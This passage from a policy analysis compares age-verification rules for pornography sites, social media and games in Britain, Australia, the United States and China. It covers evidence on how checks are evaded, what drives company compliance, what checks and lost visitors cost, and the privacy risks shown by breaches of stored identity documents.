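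The American evidence has the strongest design because the states adopted their laws at different times, so researchers can compare a state with a new law to states without one. Britain and Australia each changed the rules for the whole country at once, which left no unaffected group at home for comparison. The laws also differ in what they restrict. The American laws and the strictest British duties are meant to keep minors away from pornography. Australia's rule bars under-16s from having social media accounts but still lets them watch without an account.

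### Britain's checks, site by site

Britain's main duties to protect children online took effect in late July 2025. In the second half of that year, 32 services completed 69 million age checks. Checks peaked in August and then declined, probably because many services kept the result of a user's first check. The total shows that companies deployed the systems, but it does not include children who saw the request and closed the page.

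Ofcom's tracking study of 8- to 14-year-olds gives more direct evidence of what children did. Of the 701 children tracked between October 2025 and March 2026, 8% (about 56) visited at least one pornography service within a month. Half of those children visited only services with age checks, while the other half visited services that showed pornography to anyone, and Ofcom concludes that they most likely saw some.

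Eighty-seven percent of visits lasted under 30 seconds. This fits Ofcom's interpretation that many children were moving quickly from site to site, perhaps looking for one without a check. The children who visited such services tried an average of five in a month. But accidental clicks also produce short visits, so the 87% figure alone can't show how much difference the checks made.

The direct before-and-after comparison covers only the five children who visited pornography services in both rounds of the study. Their visits to Pornhub, which introduced age checks in July 2025, fell from 122 to 8, but four of the five visited more services in the second round than in the first. One 14-year-old boy used only Pornhub in the first round and visited 25 services in the second.

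Five children are too few for a national estimate. They were also older by the second round, and Pornhub stopped accepting new British users in February 2026, before that round ended. Still, their behavior suggests how a check can work well on one site but fail to stop a child who keeps looking.

Search engines made sites without age checks easier to find. Of the children who visited pornography services, 62% went to one directly from a search engine at least once. In one session, a 14-year-old boy switched between Google and 15 pornography services for 25 minutes, ending with a minute and a half on a site that had no age check.

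Ofcom ran similar searches itself, without logging in. In May 2026, a third of Google's first-page results for general pornography terms led to sites with neither an age check nor a block on British visitors, and 90% of the searches returned at least one such site. In a June test of Bing, the figures were 54% and 98%, though Ofcom warns that differences in method make the two search engines hard to compare. British law requires search engines to minimize children's exposure to pornography, but not to check ages.

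### Where the British visitors went

Ofcom tracked the estimated daily visitors to 58 pornography services from April 2025 to January 2026. Visitor numbers fell sharply at the 41 services that introduced age checks around July 2025 and kept them. Numbers at the 17 services that never had checks stayed broadly stable on average, but 10 of them gained visitors, by between 8% and 365%. One grew from nearly 10,000 visitors a day to about 25,000.

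If everyone who left the checked sites had moved to these 17, their average would have risen noticeably. Some of the missing visitors probably went to the thousands of adult sites outside the sample, and others watched less. Some used a VPN, which can remove a visitor from the British count. The traffic estimates also don't show ages, and most of the people who left were presumably adults.

Techdirt's *UK Age Verification Data Confirms What Critics Always Predicted* (2025) draws a stronger conclusion from a Washington Post analysis of 90 large sites, arguing that age-verification laws don't protect children and drive users to sites that ignore the rules. Traffic data can support the claim about where users went but not the one about children, because a site's visitor total doesn't show whether minors who stopped visiting found another site or gave up.

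The number of people in Britain using a VPN on a given day also doubled to about 1.5 million after the checks began, then fell to about 900,000. The doubling implies about 750,000 daily users beforehand, so the lasting increase was around 150,000 people, or 20%. These totals include adults and people who use VPNs for work or privacy, so they don't show how many children used one to get past a check. In surveys, relatively few children said they had.

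### Why checks can work at each site but not across the sector

Larger services are much more likely to comply, which helps to explain why Ofcom found checks working at individual sites but not yet across the sector. By April 2026, around 90% of the services with the most traffic had checks, compared with 25% or fewer of those with the least. Smaller companies may struggle to pay for checks and to cope with losing visitors. Even among the 100 most popular services, 26 were still showing pornography to British visitors without a check in June 2026, and another ten had blocked Britain altogether.

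Each new age check also gives people who don't want to prove their age a reason to use sites without one. Since January 2026, the number of top-100 services with checks has fallen steadily as unchecked sites have become more popular. That number can fall even if no company removes its checks.

The regulator has opened 23 investigations into the providers of 88 adult services, and 73% of those services have since introduced age checks or blocked British users. But its traffic data cover about 21,000 adult sites, and a new site can attract visitors before anyone investigates it.

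On social media, age checks mainly determine what British children see, because children are still allowed to use most platforms. The share of 11- to 17-year-olds who recalled seeing harmful content in the previous four weeks was 70% in spring 2025 and 73% late that year, though the share who said they had seen something that upset or scared them fell from 29% to 24%. Faulty age checks are only one possible reason why reported exposure to harmful content did not fall. A platform can identify a child correctly and still fail to recognize a harmful video, or recommend it anyway.

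There are signs, though, that identification was part of the problem. Of the nine social media services Ofcom examined, four relied first on age inference. The other five required an active check for adult material, but four of those five used facial estimation without a challenge age, which makes it easier for older teenagers to pass as adults. About one in ten 15- to 17-year-olds still spent time on dating services in December 2025, even though checks there are supposed to keep minors out entirely.

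### Australia's removed accounts and the children who kept theirs

Platforms in Australia removed or restricted 4.7 million accounts in the first days of the under-16 rule. By June 2026 the government put the total above 5 million, according to AdNews' *Penalties doubled for breaches of social media age ban* (2026), but it also said that many under-16s were still using social media.

eSafety's evaluation helps to explain how both statements can be true. Just before the rule began, the regulator surveyed 4,121 children aged 10 to 16 and one parent of each, and it plans to follow them for more than two years. The three-month results cover only 803 of them, because eSafety contacted just part of the sample again and excluded anyone who was by then 16.

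Australia has roughly two million children aged 10 to 15, so the 13% who went from having an account to having none would be about 260,000 children nationwide. Platforms had removed or restricted about 18 accounts for each of those 260,000. Duplicate accounts explain some of the difference, but many of the accounts were probably dormant, since the survey counted an account only if the child had used that platform in the previous four weeks.

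Most children who had an account before the rule kept at least one. Only 35% of the earlier account holders said a platform had shut down or deactivated an account because of the new law. eSafety asked the 357 children who still had accounts why they did, and let them choose more than one reason:

| Reason for still having an account | Share |
|---|---|
| The platform had not yet asked for proof of age | 50.2% |
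| The account listed an age of 16 or over | 37.1% |
| The platform's check got the child's age wrong | 18.2% |
| The child used another method, such as make-up or someone else's ID | 12.0% |
| A parent helped the child get around the restriction | 10.9% |
| The child opened a new account after losing one | 8.5% |
| The child used a VPN | 7.4% |

Half of these children had at least one account on which the platform had never asked them to prove their age. Before the rule took effect, eSafety had told companies that a self-declared age would not be enough, but a false birth date often still worked. One parent reported that a daughter's accounts stayed active even though she had signed up with her real date of birth. Another said that a face check had estimated both of their children, aged 13 and 15, to be over 16.

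Children may be more willing to blame the platform than to admit they got around the age check, so these answers could understate evasion. Another explanation for the low figures, from eSafety, is that children had little need for a VPN when their accounts still worked.

The restrictions may already have had side effects, although other changes over the same months could also explain the figures. The share of children who used messaging services at least daily rose from 40.5% to 52.3%, and daily online gaming rose from 26.4% to 29.0%. How often they used AI chatbots did not change significantly. Among parents whose children had recently used social media, the share who did not know about it rose from 23% to 33%. Some parents may have assumed that the new rule was keeping their children off social media.

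### Why some Australian teenagers came back

A separate group of researchers found an even weaker result among older children. They surveyed Australian teenagers in March and April 2026, with American teenagers for comparison, and found that about 27% of 14- and 15-year-olds were complying with the ban, according to the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute. In a second survey in June, compliance had fallen to 6%, according to the Max Planck Society's *Social media*. The share of that age group who had used a banned platform in the previous seven days rose from 64% to 92%.

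*Why Bans Fail* (Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues, 2026) attributes the low compliance to a tipping point. A teenager who leaves Instagram while friends stay loses contact with them, so obeying the ban is easier when more of the others obey it. On average, the teenagers said they would quit if about two-thirds of their peers did. With only 27% complying, those who had quit expecting others to do the same had a reason to return, and each return gave those still off the platforms another reason to go back. In June, half of the teenagers said they had left at least one banned platform and later gone back.

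eSafety's survey gives some support to the idea that children were watching one another. The share who agreed that most children their age used social media fell from 85% to 74% in the first three months. That is movement in the direction the ban needs, but nowhere near the point at which most teenagers said they would leave.

The drop from 27% to 6% may exaggerate how much changed. The researchers could compare only 93 teenagers across both surveys, although compliance fell sharply among them too. The spring figure may also have overstated compliance. At about the same time, eSafety found that 81.5% of a younger group had used a restricted platform, though it asked about four weeks instead of seven days, and much of that use was on YouTube. The 92% measures use, but the law restricts only accounts.

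Peer pressure can't be the whole explanation either. Sixty percent of the 14- and 15-year-olds had not had an account deleted by any platform, so most could stay without doing anything. Of those who kept using the platforms, 22% said a parent, older sibling or other adult had helped them open a new account after losing one.

Australia's regulator, eSafety, published a compliance update at the end of March 2026 and announced a move toward enforcement, having flagged five platforms for concern. In June, according to AdNews, the government said it would double the maximum penalty and let eSafety demand evidence from platforms about how they keep under-16s out. eSafety would also be able to demand documents from app stores and age-check suppliers, which could show whether a platform's claims were true.

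On October 20, *Social media ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) cited a Bloomberg report that Australia was set to sue Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube over the rule. Two days later, *Meta Sued in Australia Over Alleged Harm to Children* (de Guzman, 2026) reported a separate class action against Meta.

The three-month survey predates most of this. Many platforms had barely begun to apply the law, so later results could be quite different. eSafety scheduled further rounds for June and July 2026, the end of 2026 and the end of 2027. It also plans to use passive smartphone tracking, which would make it less dependent on what children say.

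### What Americans did when Pornhub closed

Louisiana's law of January 2023 was the first in the United States to require age verification on pornography sites. By January 2026, 25 states had active laws, and 16 of them explicitly called for government-issued identification, according to *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (2026). The Supreme Court upheld the Texas law in June 2025.

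Pornhub blocked access from nearly every US state that passed a law requiring proof of age, for adults as well as minors. Some other sites introduced age checks. XVideos and XNXX, Pornhub's two largest competitors, changed nothing and relied on the difficulty of enforcing a state law against a foreign company.

Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, measured the result with browsing records from 2022 to 2024 for a rotating panel of about 550,000 American internet users. The records come from Comscore, which pays people to install tracking software. It assigns each device to a fixed home region, so a Texan using a VPN is still counted in Texas. For each state, they compared viewing in the weeks before and after Pornhub blocked access there with viewing over the same weeks in states where it was still available.

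Before the restrictions, the average device spent 4.68 minutes a week on the 25 largest adult sites. The researchers divided that time according to what happened afterwards:

| What happened to the viewing time | Minutes per device per week | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed on sites that never restricted access | 2.29 | 49% |
| Continued on restricted sites, probably through VPNs | 1.41 | 30% |
| Moved from restricted to unrestricted sites | 0.49 | 10% |
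| Stopped | 0.49 | 10% |

Time on Pornhub fell by 54%, so looking only at that site would have made the laws seem far more effective. Almost all the displaced viewing went to XVideos and XNXX. The researchers saw no meaningful movement to obscure sites outside the top 25, presumably because two of the biggest were still open. In Britain, the ten most popular sites all have checks, so people who want to avoid checks have to look for less popular sites.

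The VPN figure is an inference, since the records don't show whether a VPN was on. Brown and colleagues attribute the time people still spent on blocked sites to VPNs because there were few other ways to reach them. Some of that time could come from people reading Pornhub's notice about the block, or from devices assigned to the wrong state. But accidental visits should have become rarer as people learned about the block, and the remaining time stayed about the same.

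A bigger limitation is that the panel contains only adults, so the 10% of viewing that stopped was by people the laws were not meant to restrict. Because Pornhub shut out everyone, the study mostly measures the effect of closing a site to a whole state, and it can't show how well an identity check separates a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old.

The only evidence about minors is indirect, and it conflicts. Adults aged 18 to 24 reduced their viewing less than those aged 25 to 44, apparently because they used VPNs more, and teenagers might behave similarly. But viewing on desktop computers fell more in households with children than in those without, which could mean that children using the family computer were easier to stop. Total viewing fell by 15% or less in every group the researchers examined.

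The panel also misses private browsing windows, which many people use for pornography. Desktop computers make up 87% of its devices, while Pornhub says about 92% of its American visits come from mobile devices. The 50-30-10-10 split is good evidence that all these responses matter, but the exact shares may differ nationwide.

### Searches, visits and sites without checks

Search data show changes in the same directions. *Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2026) used a synthetic control, which combines data from states without a law to estimate what would have happened in a state that passed one if it had not. Three months after the laws passed, searches for the largest site that complied were 51% lower than expected, searches for a large site that did not comply were 48.1% higher, and searches for VPN services were 23.6% higher.

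These percentages can't be added, because Google Trends reports relative interest, not the number of searches. If both sites had started with 100 searches, the total would have fallen from 200 to about 197. If the compliant site had started with 100 and the other with 50, the total would have fallen from 150 to about 123, a drop of 18%. Lang and colleagues think overall consumption probably did decrease, but their search figures can't show by how much. Google also locates people by their internet address, so searches made through a VPN may be missing from the state's data.

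*Are you 18?* (Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) compared visits to 24 popular adult sites in five states that had laws and ten that did not. Brown and colleagues report that this third study also found a shift toward non-compliant sites and an overall fall in visits. Three teams with different data thus found that the laws moved some users elsewhere, and the two with visit or viewing data also found that total use fell.

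Compliance was still low when researchers at Georgia Tech searched websites for age-verification software. They detected it on more than 1,500 sites in Georgia and Texas, but only about 30 of those were among the thousand most popular websites. Their automated search could miss checks that appear after login, so the true number may be higher. They also found the software on more than 500 sites in New York, which had no such mandate. Most of those sites appeared to be covered by other states' laws, so one state's law can lead a company to check visitors elsewhere.

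### Coverage, identification and evasion compared

The American figures fit the formula for a control's effect almost exactly. After the displacement, restricted sites accounted for 1.90 of the original 4.68 minutes, so coverage was about 0.406. Pornhub turned everyone away, so identification can count as perfect for this purpose. People continued to spend 1.41 of the 1.90 minutes on restricted sites, which puts evasion at about 0.742:

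0.406 × 1 × (1 − 0.742) ≈ 0.105

The result matches the roughly 10% of viewing that stopped. The other two cases don't have figures complete enough for the same calculation, but the evidence is good enough to identify the main weakness in each:

| | Coverage | Identification | Evasion | Weakest part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British pornography sites | The largest sites comply, but most small ones don't | Fairly strong where sites follow the guidance | VPN use doubled, then mostly fell back | Coverage |
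| Australian social media | The rule applies to most of the popular platforms | Platforms often did not ask for proof | False ages were common, VPNs less so | Identification |
| Pornography sites in US states | About half of viewing was on sites that ignored the laws | Mostly untested, because Pornhub blocked everyone | VPNs preserved more than half of viewing on restricted sites | Coverage, closely followed by evasion |

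In the American calculation, evasion had a smaller effect than incomplete coverage. Coverage was probably also the harder problem, because if VPNs had stopped working, many of their users could have opened XVideos instead. Brown and colleagues make a similar point about proposals to have phones verify a user's age and pass it on to websites. Such a system could work even when a VPN is on, but people could still move to sites that ignore the signal.

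How a site complies may also affect how many people evade the check. A British adult can usually pass one with a selfie faster than they could set up a VPN. Adults in Texas have no legitimate way into Pornhub, so they need a VPN to keep using it. That could be one reason VPNs preserved so much American viewing while British VPN use fell back after its initial jump, though nobody has tested this directly.

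Australia has less trouble with coverage because teenagers want to be where their friends are, and a small, unregulated app is a poor substitute for Snapchat if their friends don't use it. Better identification should therefore achieve more on social media there than it would on pornography sites. But it would also give children more reason to evade the checks, so the share who cited a VPN (7.4%) is a poor guide to what will happen once platforms ask everyone for proof of age. Even perfect checks on accounts would not affect the roughly 30% of children who were using a restricted platform without their own account.

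## Why companies comply, and what it costs them

A company that checks ages has to pay for the checks, and it loses some of its visitors. If it cares only about money, it will comply when:

**chance of a penalty × size of the penalty > cost of complying**

A company that doesn't comply can be fined, lose its licence or be removed from app stores. Chinese regulators can often take away a licence or an app store listing quickly, whereas Western regulators usually have to find the offender and prove a breach first.

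### What the Chinese state can withhold

A company needs a licence for each online game it publishes in China. The National Press and Publication Administration approved no new games from late July 2021 until April 2022, and the three-hour weekly limit took effect during this freeze. The first list after approvals resumed had 45 games, none of them from Tencent or its largest rival, NetEase. Officials gave no public reason for the freeze, so it may not have been a punishment for weak enforcement. But in September 2021 they summoned both companies and demanded that they apply the new limits strictly, and a company waiting for licences has a strong reason to comply.

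App stores help enforce the licence requirement. Apple removed about 39,000 games from its Chinese store on the last day of 2020, its deadline for showing a licence, according to the research firm Qimai. The government can also order stores to remove a particular app, as the Cyberspace Administration did with the ride-hailing app Didi in July 2021 over the company's handling of personal data. New customers could not download the app until January 2023, and in the meantime the regulator fined Didi 8.03 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion).

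A suspension can be limited to one feature. In June 2020 Beijing's internet regulator made the social network Weibo stop updating its list of trending topics for a week. Regulators also run campaigns against many companies at once. A three-month campaign against misuse of AI began in April 2025, and by June the Cyberspace Administration reported that it had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products.

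Ordinary fines matter less than the threat of losing permission to sell games. The Xiamen company's fine of 100,000 yuan was small compared with the value of that permission. Still, the company neglected the limits even though it had a licensed business to lose, and a severe penalty doesn't deter a company that expects nobody to check.

### Investigations and fines in Britain

Of the 88 adult services in Ofcom's 23 investigations, 73% had added checks or blocked British users by July 2026. Ofcom had also fined seven providers, responsible for 24 sites, a total of £4.38 million, or about £180,000 per site. The fines ranged from £50,000 for Itai Tech to £1.35 million for 8579 LLC.

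The investigations probably made a difference, because 73% is far above the rate among low-traffic pornography services generally, though some of the 64 might have added checks anyway. Ofcom chooses its targets partly by whether they are gaining users because they have no checks. When it sets a fine, it considers how much the company profited from the breach.

Britain's Online Safety Act allows fines of up to £18 million or 10% of a company's worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, but a company abroad may refuse to pay. In October 2025 the regulator, Ofcom, fined 4chan, an American message board, £20,000 for failing to answer a request for information. 4chan had already sued Ofcom in an American court, and its lawyer said it would not pay.

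A country can block a site without the company's cooperation. In October 2024, in a case brought by two child-protection groups, the Paris Court of Appeal ordered French internet providers to block several pornography sites based outside the European Union that did not check users' ages. British law also lets Ofcom ask a court for such an order. A block removes a site from ordinary browsing in that country, but people with a VPN can still reach it.

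Ofcom has also obtained changes without imposing a penalty. The dating services it examined began to introduce challenge ages and liveness detection after it raised problems with them. Google and Bing agreed to explore ways of making pornography sites without age checks harder to find.

### Australia's larger fines, so far unused

In Australia a court, not the regulator, decides the main penalty. The original maximum was 150,000 "penalty units", whose dollar value changes over time. That was worth A$54.6 million when the eSafety Commissioner's *Social media age restrictions* gave the figure.

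In June 2026 the Australian government promised to double the maximum penalty to A$99 million, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Stronger powers and double the penalties for world-leading social media law*. The House of Representatives passed the necessary bill on July 1, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Australia*, and a Senate committee recommended it in August, according to MLex's *Australian Senate inquiry backs stronger enforcement powers for social-media ban* (2026). By October the doubled maximum was in place and stood at A$109.2 million, or about US$76 million, according to the Chinese news service Phoenix Technology. That amount is consistent with the promised A$99 million if the maximum is now 300,000 penalty units and the value of a unit rose from A$330 to A$364.

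No platform had paid a fine when the government announced the increase, according to The Nightly's *Sweeping changes to under-16 social media ban*. None had paid by October 20 either, because the regulator had not yet filed its expected case over five services, Stanciuc reports. The regulator's new powers to demand evidence also let it summon platforms' current and former employees for questioning. These powers may matter more than the doubled fine, because it has so far been hard to prove what each platform did or failed to do.

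Even the doubled fine is small for the largest companies. Meta's 2024 revenue was $164.5 billion, or about $76 million every four hours. Another online safety law, which Parliament passed in November, could expose technology companies to multibillion-dollar fines for failing to prevent foreseeable harms, according to ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law* (2026). The maximum fine under that law is 5% of a company's worldwide revenue, Punjabi Jagran reports, which for Meta would be more than $8 billion. That maximum is for breaching a broader duty, and is not the penalty for letting a 15-year-old keep an account.

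### What a check costs

Before Britain's main duties took effect, Ofcom estimated that an age check would cost between 5p and 30p. It later collected figures from companies that bought checks from outside suppliers. The median cost was about 6p, and most companies paid 10p or less. These figures are average costs per check, because some suppliers charge a fixed fee or a subscription and others offer volume discounts.

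The method makes less difference to the price than one might expect:

| Method | Cost of one check to the service |
|---|---|
| Digital identity service | Usually nothing |
| Mobile-operator check or open banking | Within or below the range of 5p to 30p |
| Photo ID matching | Low at the median, but slightly above 30p for a few social media companies |
| Other listed methods, including facial estimation | Generally between 5p and 30p, mostly near the lower end |

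Companies don't seem to choose which methods to offer based on price. Most said they looked at factors such as accuracy, privacy and ease of use, and treated cost as secondary if they considered it at all.

Setting up a system typically cost tens of thousands of pounds, for engineering, testing and user support. Some companies paid nothing because they already had a supplier or had installed the same system for another country. A few reported up to several million pounds, but they had included running costs. Companies that build their own systems can spend far more. Some of these companies estimated their worldwide running costs at tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of pounds a year, though this appeared to be a small part of their turnover.

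A service can spend less on age checks by checking fewer people. Social media services that ask for proof of age only when a user tries to open adult material don't have to check most of their users. A site without accounts, however, may not recognize returning visitors and may have to pay to check them again.

### Lost visitors cost more than the checks

Estimated daily visits to about 21,000 adult sites in Britain fell by roughly a third after the checks began. That figure includes sites that never added a check, so those that did must have lost more on average. VPN use probably explains part of the fall, but in a survey by the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a child-protection charity, 47% of adults said they had cut down on pornography since the checks began.

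Companies lose visitors partly because people abandon the check, as happened to the company that withdrew digital identity services after a week. What a site shows before the check may affect how many people give up. Ofcom recommends showing a blank page until visitors have proved their age, and 45% of the sites with checks that children visited in its tracking study did this. Another 39% showed blurred images first, and 14% showed clear ones. Companies presumably hope that visitors who have seen some of the content will be more willing to finish the check, but children also spent longer on the sites that showed clear images.

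Losing visitors hurts some companies' revenue more than others'. Several companies told Ofcom that their revenue had fallen, and one said it was now harder to make a profit in Britain. But some evidence from companies suggested that revenue could hold steady because the visitors who stayed were more active. A site that sells subscriptions can survive the loss of casual visitors more easily than one that depends on advertising. Ofcom concluded that the direct costs of checks were not prohibitive for the companies it examined, but that lost traffic appeared to discourage companies from using them.

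### An example with two sites

In this example, two free pornography sites earn their money from advertising, and one is a hundred times larger than the other. Each site earns 5p per British visitor per month, and an age check drives away a third of its visitors. The same people visit every month, so the site has to check each remaining visitor only once. These are all assumptions, as are the set-up costs, which are chosen from the range that companies reported. Only the 6p price per check comes from Ofcom's data.

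| First year | Small site | Large site |
|---|---|---|
| British visitors per month before the check | 100,000 | 10 million |
| Annual revenue before the check | £60,000 | £6,000,000 |
| Set-up | £20,000 | £50,000 |
| Checks at 6p each | £4,000 | £400,000 |
| Lost revenue | £20,000 | £2,000,000 |
| **Total cost** | **£44,000** | **£2,450,000** |
| **Share of earlier revenue** | **73%** | **41%** |

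Lost revenue makes up more than four-fifths of the large site's cost, while the small site spends as much on set-up as it loses in revenue. Most of the small site's disadvantage disappears in the second year, when neither site has to pay for set-up.

Repeated checks would change the result completely. If the small site had to check every visitor again each month, it would need 800,000 checks a year:

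800,000 × £0.06 = £48,000

After losing a third of its visitors, the site would earn only £40,000. A 6p check can therefore be a trivial expense for a subscription service but ruin a free site that can't keep a record of which visitors it has already checked.

The small site's owner might compare the £44,000 with the risk of a fine. At the average fine of about £180,000 per site, the chance of being fined in the first year would have to exceed 24% for complying to be cheaper. Ofcom had investigated 88 services, or about 0.4% of the roughly 21,000 adult sites in its traffic data. The risk is higher for a site that is growing quickly, because Ofcom looks for those, and a site that pays one fine still has to comply or risk another. But the owner of an obscure site could reasonably conclude that Ofcom wouldn't investigate it. If the owner expected a fine to be the £18 million maximum, a 0.25%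 chance of one would be enough to make complying cheaper.

### Why refusing can pay

A site that ignores the law avoids all these costs and may also gain visitors from sites that obey it, as some British sites without checks apparently did. The compliant sites then lose the advertising revenue from those visitors to their competitors.

The smallest sites have the most to gain from waiting, which fits the pattern of compliance in Britain, where around 90% of the services with the most traffic comply, compared with 25% or fewer of those with the least. Ofcom grouped the services by their traffic before the rules took effect, so the gap does not exist just because checks drove visitors away. Smaller sites could be complying less because of the cost of set-up or because they are less likely to attract Ofcom's attention, but the data are not enough to separate these two effects.

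How much business a site loses by checking ages also depends on what its competitors do. Visitors can easily go elsewhere if only one large site checks, but fewer will leave if all the large sites do, because most of the alternatives require the same proof. Enforcement against one site therefore reduces the business that others lose by complying.

Meta made a similar complaint about Australia in August 2026. According to Stanciuc, the company said it had removed access to more than 750,000 Facebook and Instagram accounts that it judged to belong to children under 16, but that platforms were not "taking a consistent approach". It wanted the operating system or app store to supply a single age signal for everyone. Meta has an obvious interest in handing the job to Apple and Google, but its point about consistency is fair. A platform that removes teenagers while its competitors keep them loses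 the teenagers and some of the friends they talk to. Teenagers' use of TikTok had fallen by only one percentage point, according to data published that month.

### What the gaming limits cost Chinese companies

Tencent lost little money directly from the limits on minors. Even if the entire fall in minors' share of spending in the year to September 2021 was lost revenue, the loss was only about 3.7% of the total. Some of that spending surely moved to adult accounts, so the true loss was smaller. NetEase told investors in 2021 that minors provided less than 1% of its game revenue.

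Tencent's revenue from games in China was 1% lower in the second quarter of 2022 than a year earlier. The company blamed its measures to protect minors, along with fewer big releases and lower spending by players. It did not say how much each contributed.

For small companies, the licence freeze was probably a bigger problem than the time limits. In December 2021 the South China Morning Post, citing the state-run *Securities Daily*, reported that about 14,000 small studios and other game-related companies had closed in the previous several months, compared with about 18,000 in the whole of 2020. The figures include advertising and merchandise businesses, and many of the companies would have failed anyway. But a studio with one unfinished game and no other income could easily run out of money during an eight-month wait, while Tencent could rely on income from its existing games.

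No comparable figures show what small studios spent on verifying names and ending minors' sessions. The state supplies the identity check, but a studio still has to connect its game to the system and keep the connection working. Wang's study of app revenue doesn't provide such figures either, since it followed only popular apps.

### Do the rules entrench large companies?

The main reason to think so is that set-up costs don't grow in proportion to a company's size. In the example, they took a third of the small site's revenue but less than 1% of the large site's. Respondents to an Ofcom consultation, including small services and civil society groups, warned that the costs could discourage investment and recruitment. Some linked the costs to decisions to close or to block British users. Most of this evidence was opinion without figures, and many respondents had an interest in lighter rules,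 but it fits the lower use of checks among small sites.

Evidence from China also gives the argument some support. Tencent's revenue from domestic games fell by about 4% in 2022, while the whole Chinese market shrank by about 10%, according to the industry's own figures. Tencent's position therefore seems to have strengthened. However, the two figures don't measure revenue in quite the same way, and a weak economy and the licence freeze, as well as the rules for minors, affected revenue that year.

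Pornography sites in Britain provide the best evidence against the argument that these laws entrench the leading companies. The largest companies there complied and lost visitors, while some small competitors ignored the law and grew. In the United States, large sites that refused to comply gained at Pornhub's expense. If entrenchment means that the leading companies keep or increase their market share, these laws have so far had the opposite effect.

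Outside suppliers also reduce the advantage that large companies have. Almost all the pornography services that Ofcom examined bought their checks from other companies, so a small site can rent a system that it could not afford to develop. Cheaper suppliers and checks that users can reuse on several sites could reduce the cost further, but they would do less to prevent the loss of visitors, which costs most free sites more than the checks do.

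Differences in enforcement reconcile the two sets of evidence. Small companies gain from ignoring a rule when they can do so safely, but when everyone has to obey, the fixed costs weigh most heavily on them and large companies are more likely to benefit. Better enforcement in Britain would reduce the reward for breaking the law, but it could also make the concerns about small companies more realistic. A regulator could limit that effect by providing a cheap shared check, as China does for games, or by accepting checks that users have already completed elsewhere.

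### Licensed companies and sites abroad

Licensing lets a regulator vet companies before they start earning money, whereas enforcement usually begins afterwards. A Chinese game company must identify itself and get approval first, so the regulator starts with a list of every legal game and the company responsible for it. A pornography site can open without approval. Ofcom then has to discover that the site is available in Britain, find out who owns it, gather evidence and give the owner a chance to respond, while the site continues to earn money.

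The number of sites makes this harder. Ofcom's investigations covered about four services each on average. At that rate, it would need about 5,500 investigations to cover 21,000 adult sites, even if no new ones appeared. It doesn't need to investigate them all, since some aren't covered by the law and many have hardly any visitors. But investigating only the top 100 would miss most British visits.

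A company's location also affects how easily a government can put pressure on it. The Chinese government can act against a company's offices, staff and bank accounts in China, whereas a site run from abroad may have nothing in Britain except visitors. The British authorities then have to act through companies they can reach, such as internet providers, search engines and app stores.

A market with a few large companies can be easier to supervise even without licences. The Australian regulator is preparing its case against five services, whose owners have businesses in the country. The regulator's problem is proving that they did too little. That process is slow, and ten months after the ban began, it had not filed a case.

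Chinese regulators can move faster partly because they have to justify less. During the 2021 licensing freeze, companies that had followed every rule waited alongside those that had not, and officials did not have to explain the delay to either group. This power is very effective at making companies obey, but it also lets a government damage a whole industry without showing that anyone broke the law.

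## What identity checks cost users in privacy and free expression

An identity check can harm users in three ways. Thieves can steal any documents the company keeps. The check can link what someone reads or writes to their legal name. Users who think they could be identified may also avoid lawful activity, even if nobody ever looks them up.

Reducing one of these harms may not reduce another. China's network identity system keeps identity numbers away from companies but lets the state see more of the services a person uses. A site that immediately deletes every identity document has little to leak, but visitors who don't believe the documents are deleted may still stay away.

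### Why companies still had the documents

In October 2025 the chat platform Discord announced that attackers had broken into a company that handled its customer support. Discord said in its *Update on a Security Incident Involving Third-Party Customer Service* (2025) that about 70,000 users may have had their identity photos exposed. The attackers claimed to have data on 5.5 million users, and social media posts mentioned up to two million identity documents, according to Biometric Update's *Discord partner’s manual age verification data breach includes selfies*. Discord disputed the larger numbers.

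Discord had said that it deleted scans once its ordinary identity checks were complete. The stolen photos came from appeals. Users who thought the check had got their age wrong could send support staff a photo of their identity document, and the photos stayed in the support system. Biometric Update's *Over-retention of age verification data has predictable result in Discord breach* pointed out that no age-assurance law required anyone to keep them. So the people at risk were largely those who had challenged a result, presumably including many adults whom the software had taken for children. A service needs an appeals process to correct such mistakes, but it must then protect the evidence people send.

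A much larger case emerged in September 2026. IDScan, a Louisiana company, checks identity documents for car rental firms, cannabis shops and entertainment venues. It told state authorities that hackers had taken data on an estimated 13 to 15 million people, according to *IDScan confirms hackers stole millions of driver's licenses during data breach* (Whittaker, 2026). A later report, *IDScan Breach Filing* (Gonzales, 2026), gives 13 million. The estimate is preliminary, and IDScan did not explain how it was calculated.

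The thieves advertised more than 153 million driver's licenses and claimed to have more than 170 million documents in all. Brian Krebs, the journalist who uncovered the sale, ran a blank search on their site and got about 11.5 million pages of roughly 15 results each, which fits the larger figure. He could not establish how many different people the records covered (KrebsOnSecurity, 2026). Some of the gap between the two figures may come from people whose licenses IDScan scanned several times.

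IDScan kept the scans in its cloud so that it could compare them with later ones. Krebs found his own license on sale, with a timestamp from June 2025, when he had rented a car. If the hackers first got in on April 1, 2026, as IDScan reported, the company had kept that scan for at least nine months. The hackers claimed to have been copying data for over a year, in which case they may have taken the scan sooner.

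Most of these checks took place at a counter or a door, so the breach is not evidence about online age checks in particular, but companies that check documents online also have to choose what to keep. Smalley (2026) reports in *Lawmakers warn ID verification companies to bolster security after September hack* that Krebs has since found more than two dozen identity-checking companies that store scans, often by default, and that their clients often have to pay extra to prevent it. Those clients save money by letting the companies store the scans, even though most of the risk falls on the people whose documents were scanned.

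Deleting documents sooner reduces that risk, but only up to a point. Suppose a company checks 100,000 different people a month. If it keeps each document for three years, it will eventually hold 3.6 million. If it deletes each one after seven days, it will hold about 23,000. Seven days was the longest period Discord allowed in a later test with another vendor, according to Fortune (2026). Early deletion greatly reduces what a thief can take in one night, but a thief who stays for five months, as IDScan's apparently did, can copy each document as it arrives and take about 500,000.

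The harm also varies from person to person. For most people the main danger is fraud, because American banks commonly accept a driver's license as proof of identity. For someone hiding from a violent former partner, a current address and photograph are more dangerous. People also can't replace their faces as they would a stolen credit card.

Government registers leak too. A 2026 breach at the French agency that issues identity documents affected 11.7 million people, according to Security Affairs' *88 ID Verification Breaches Show the Cost of Collecting Identity Data*. Moving the documents from companies to the state reduces the number of copies, but those copies can still be leaked.

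### South Korea's real-name law

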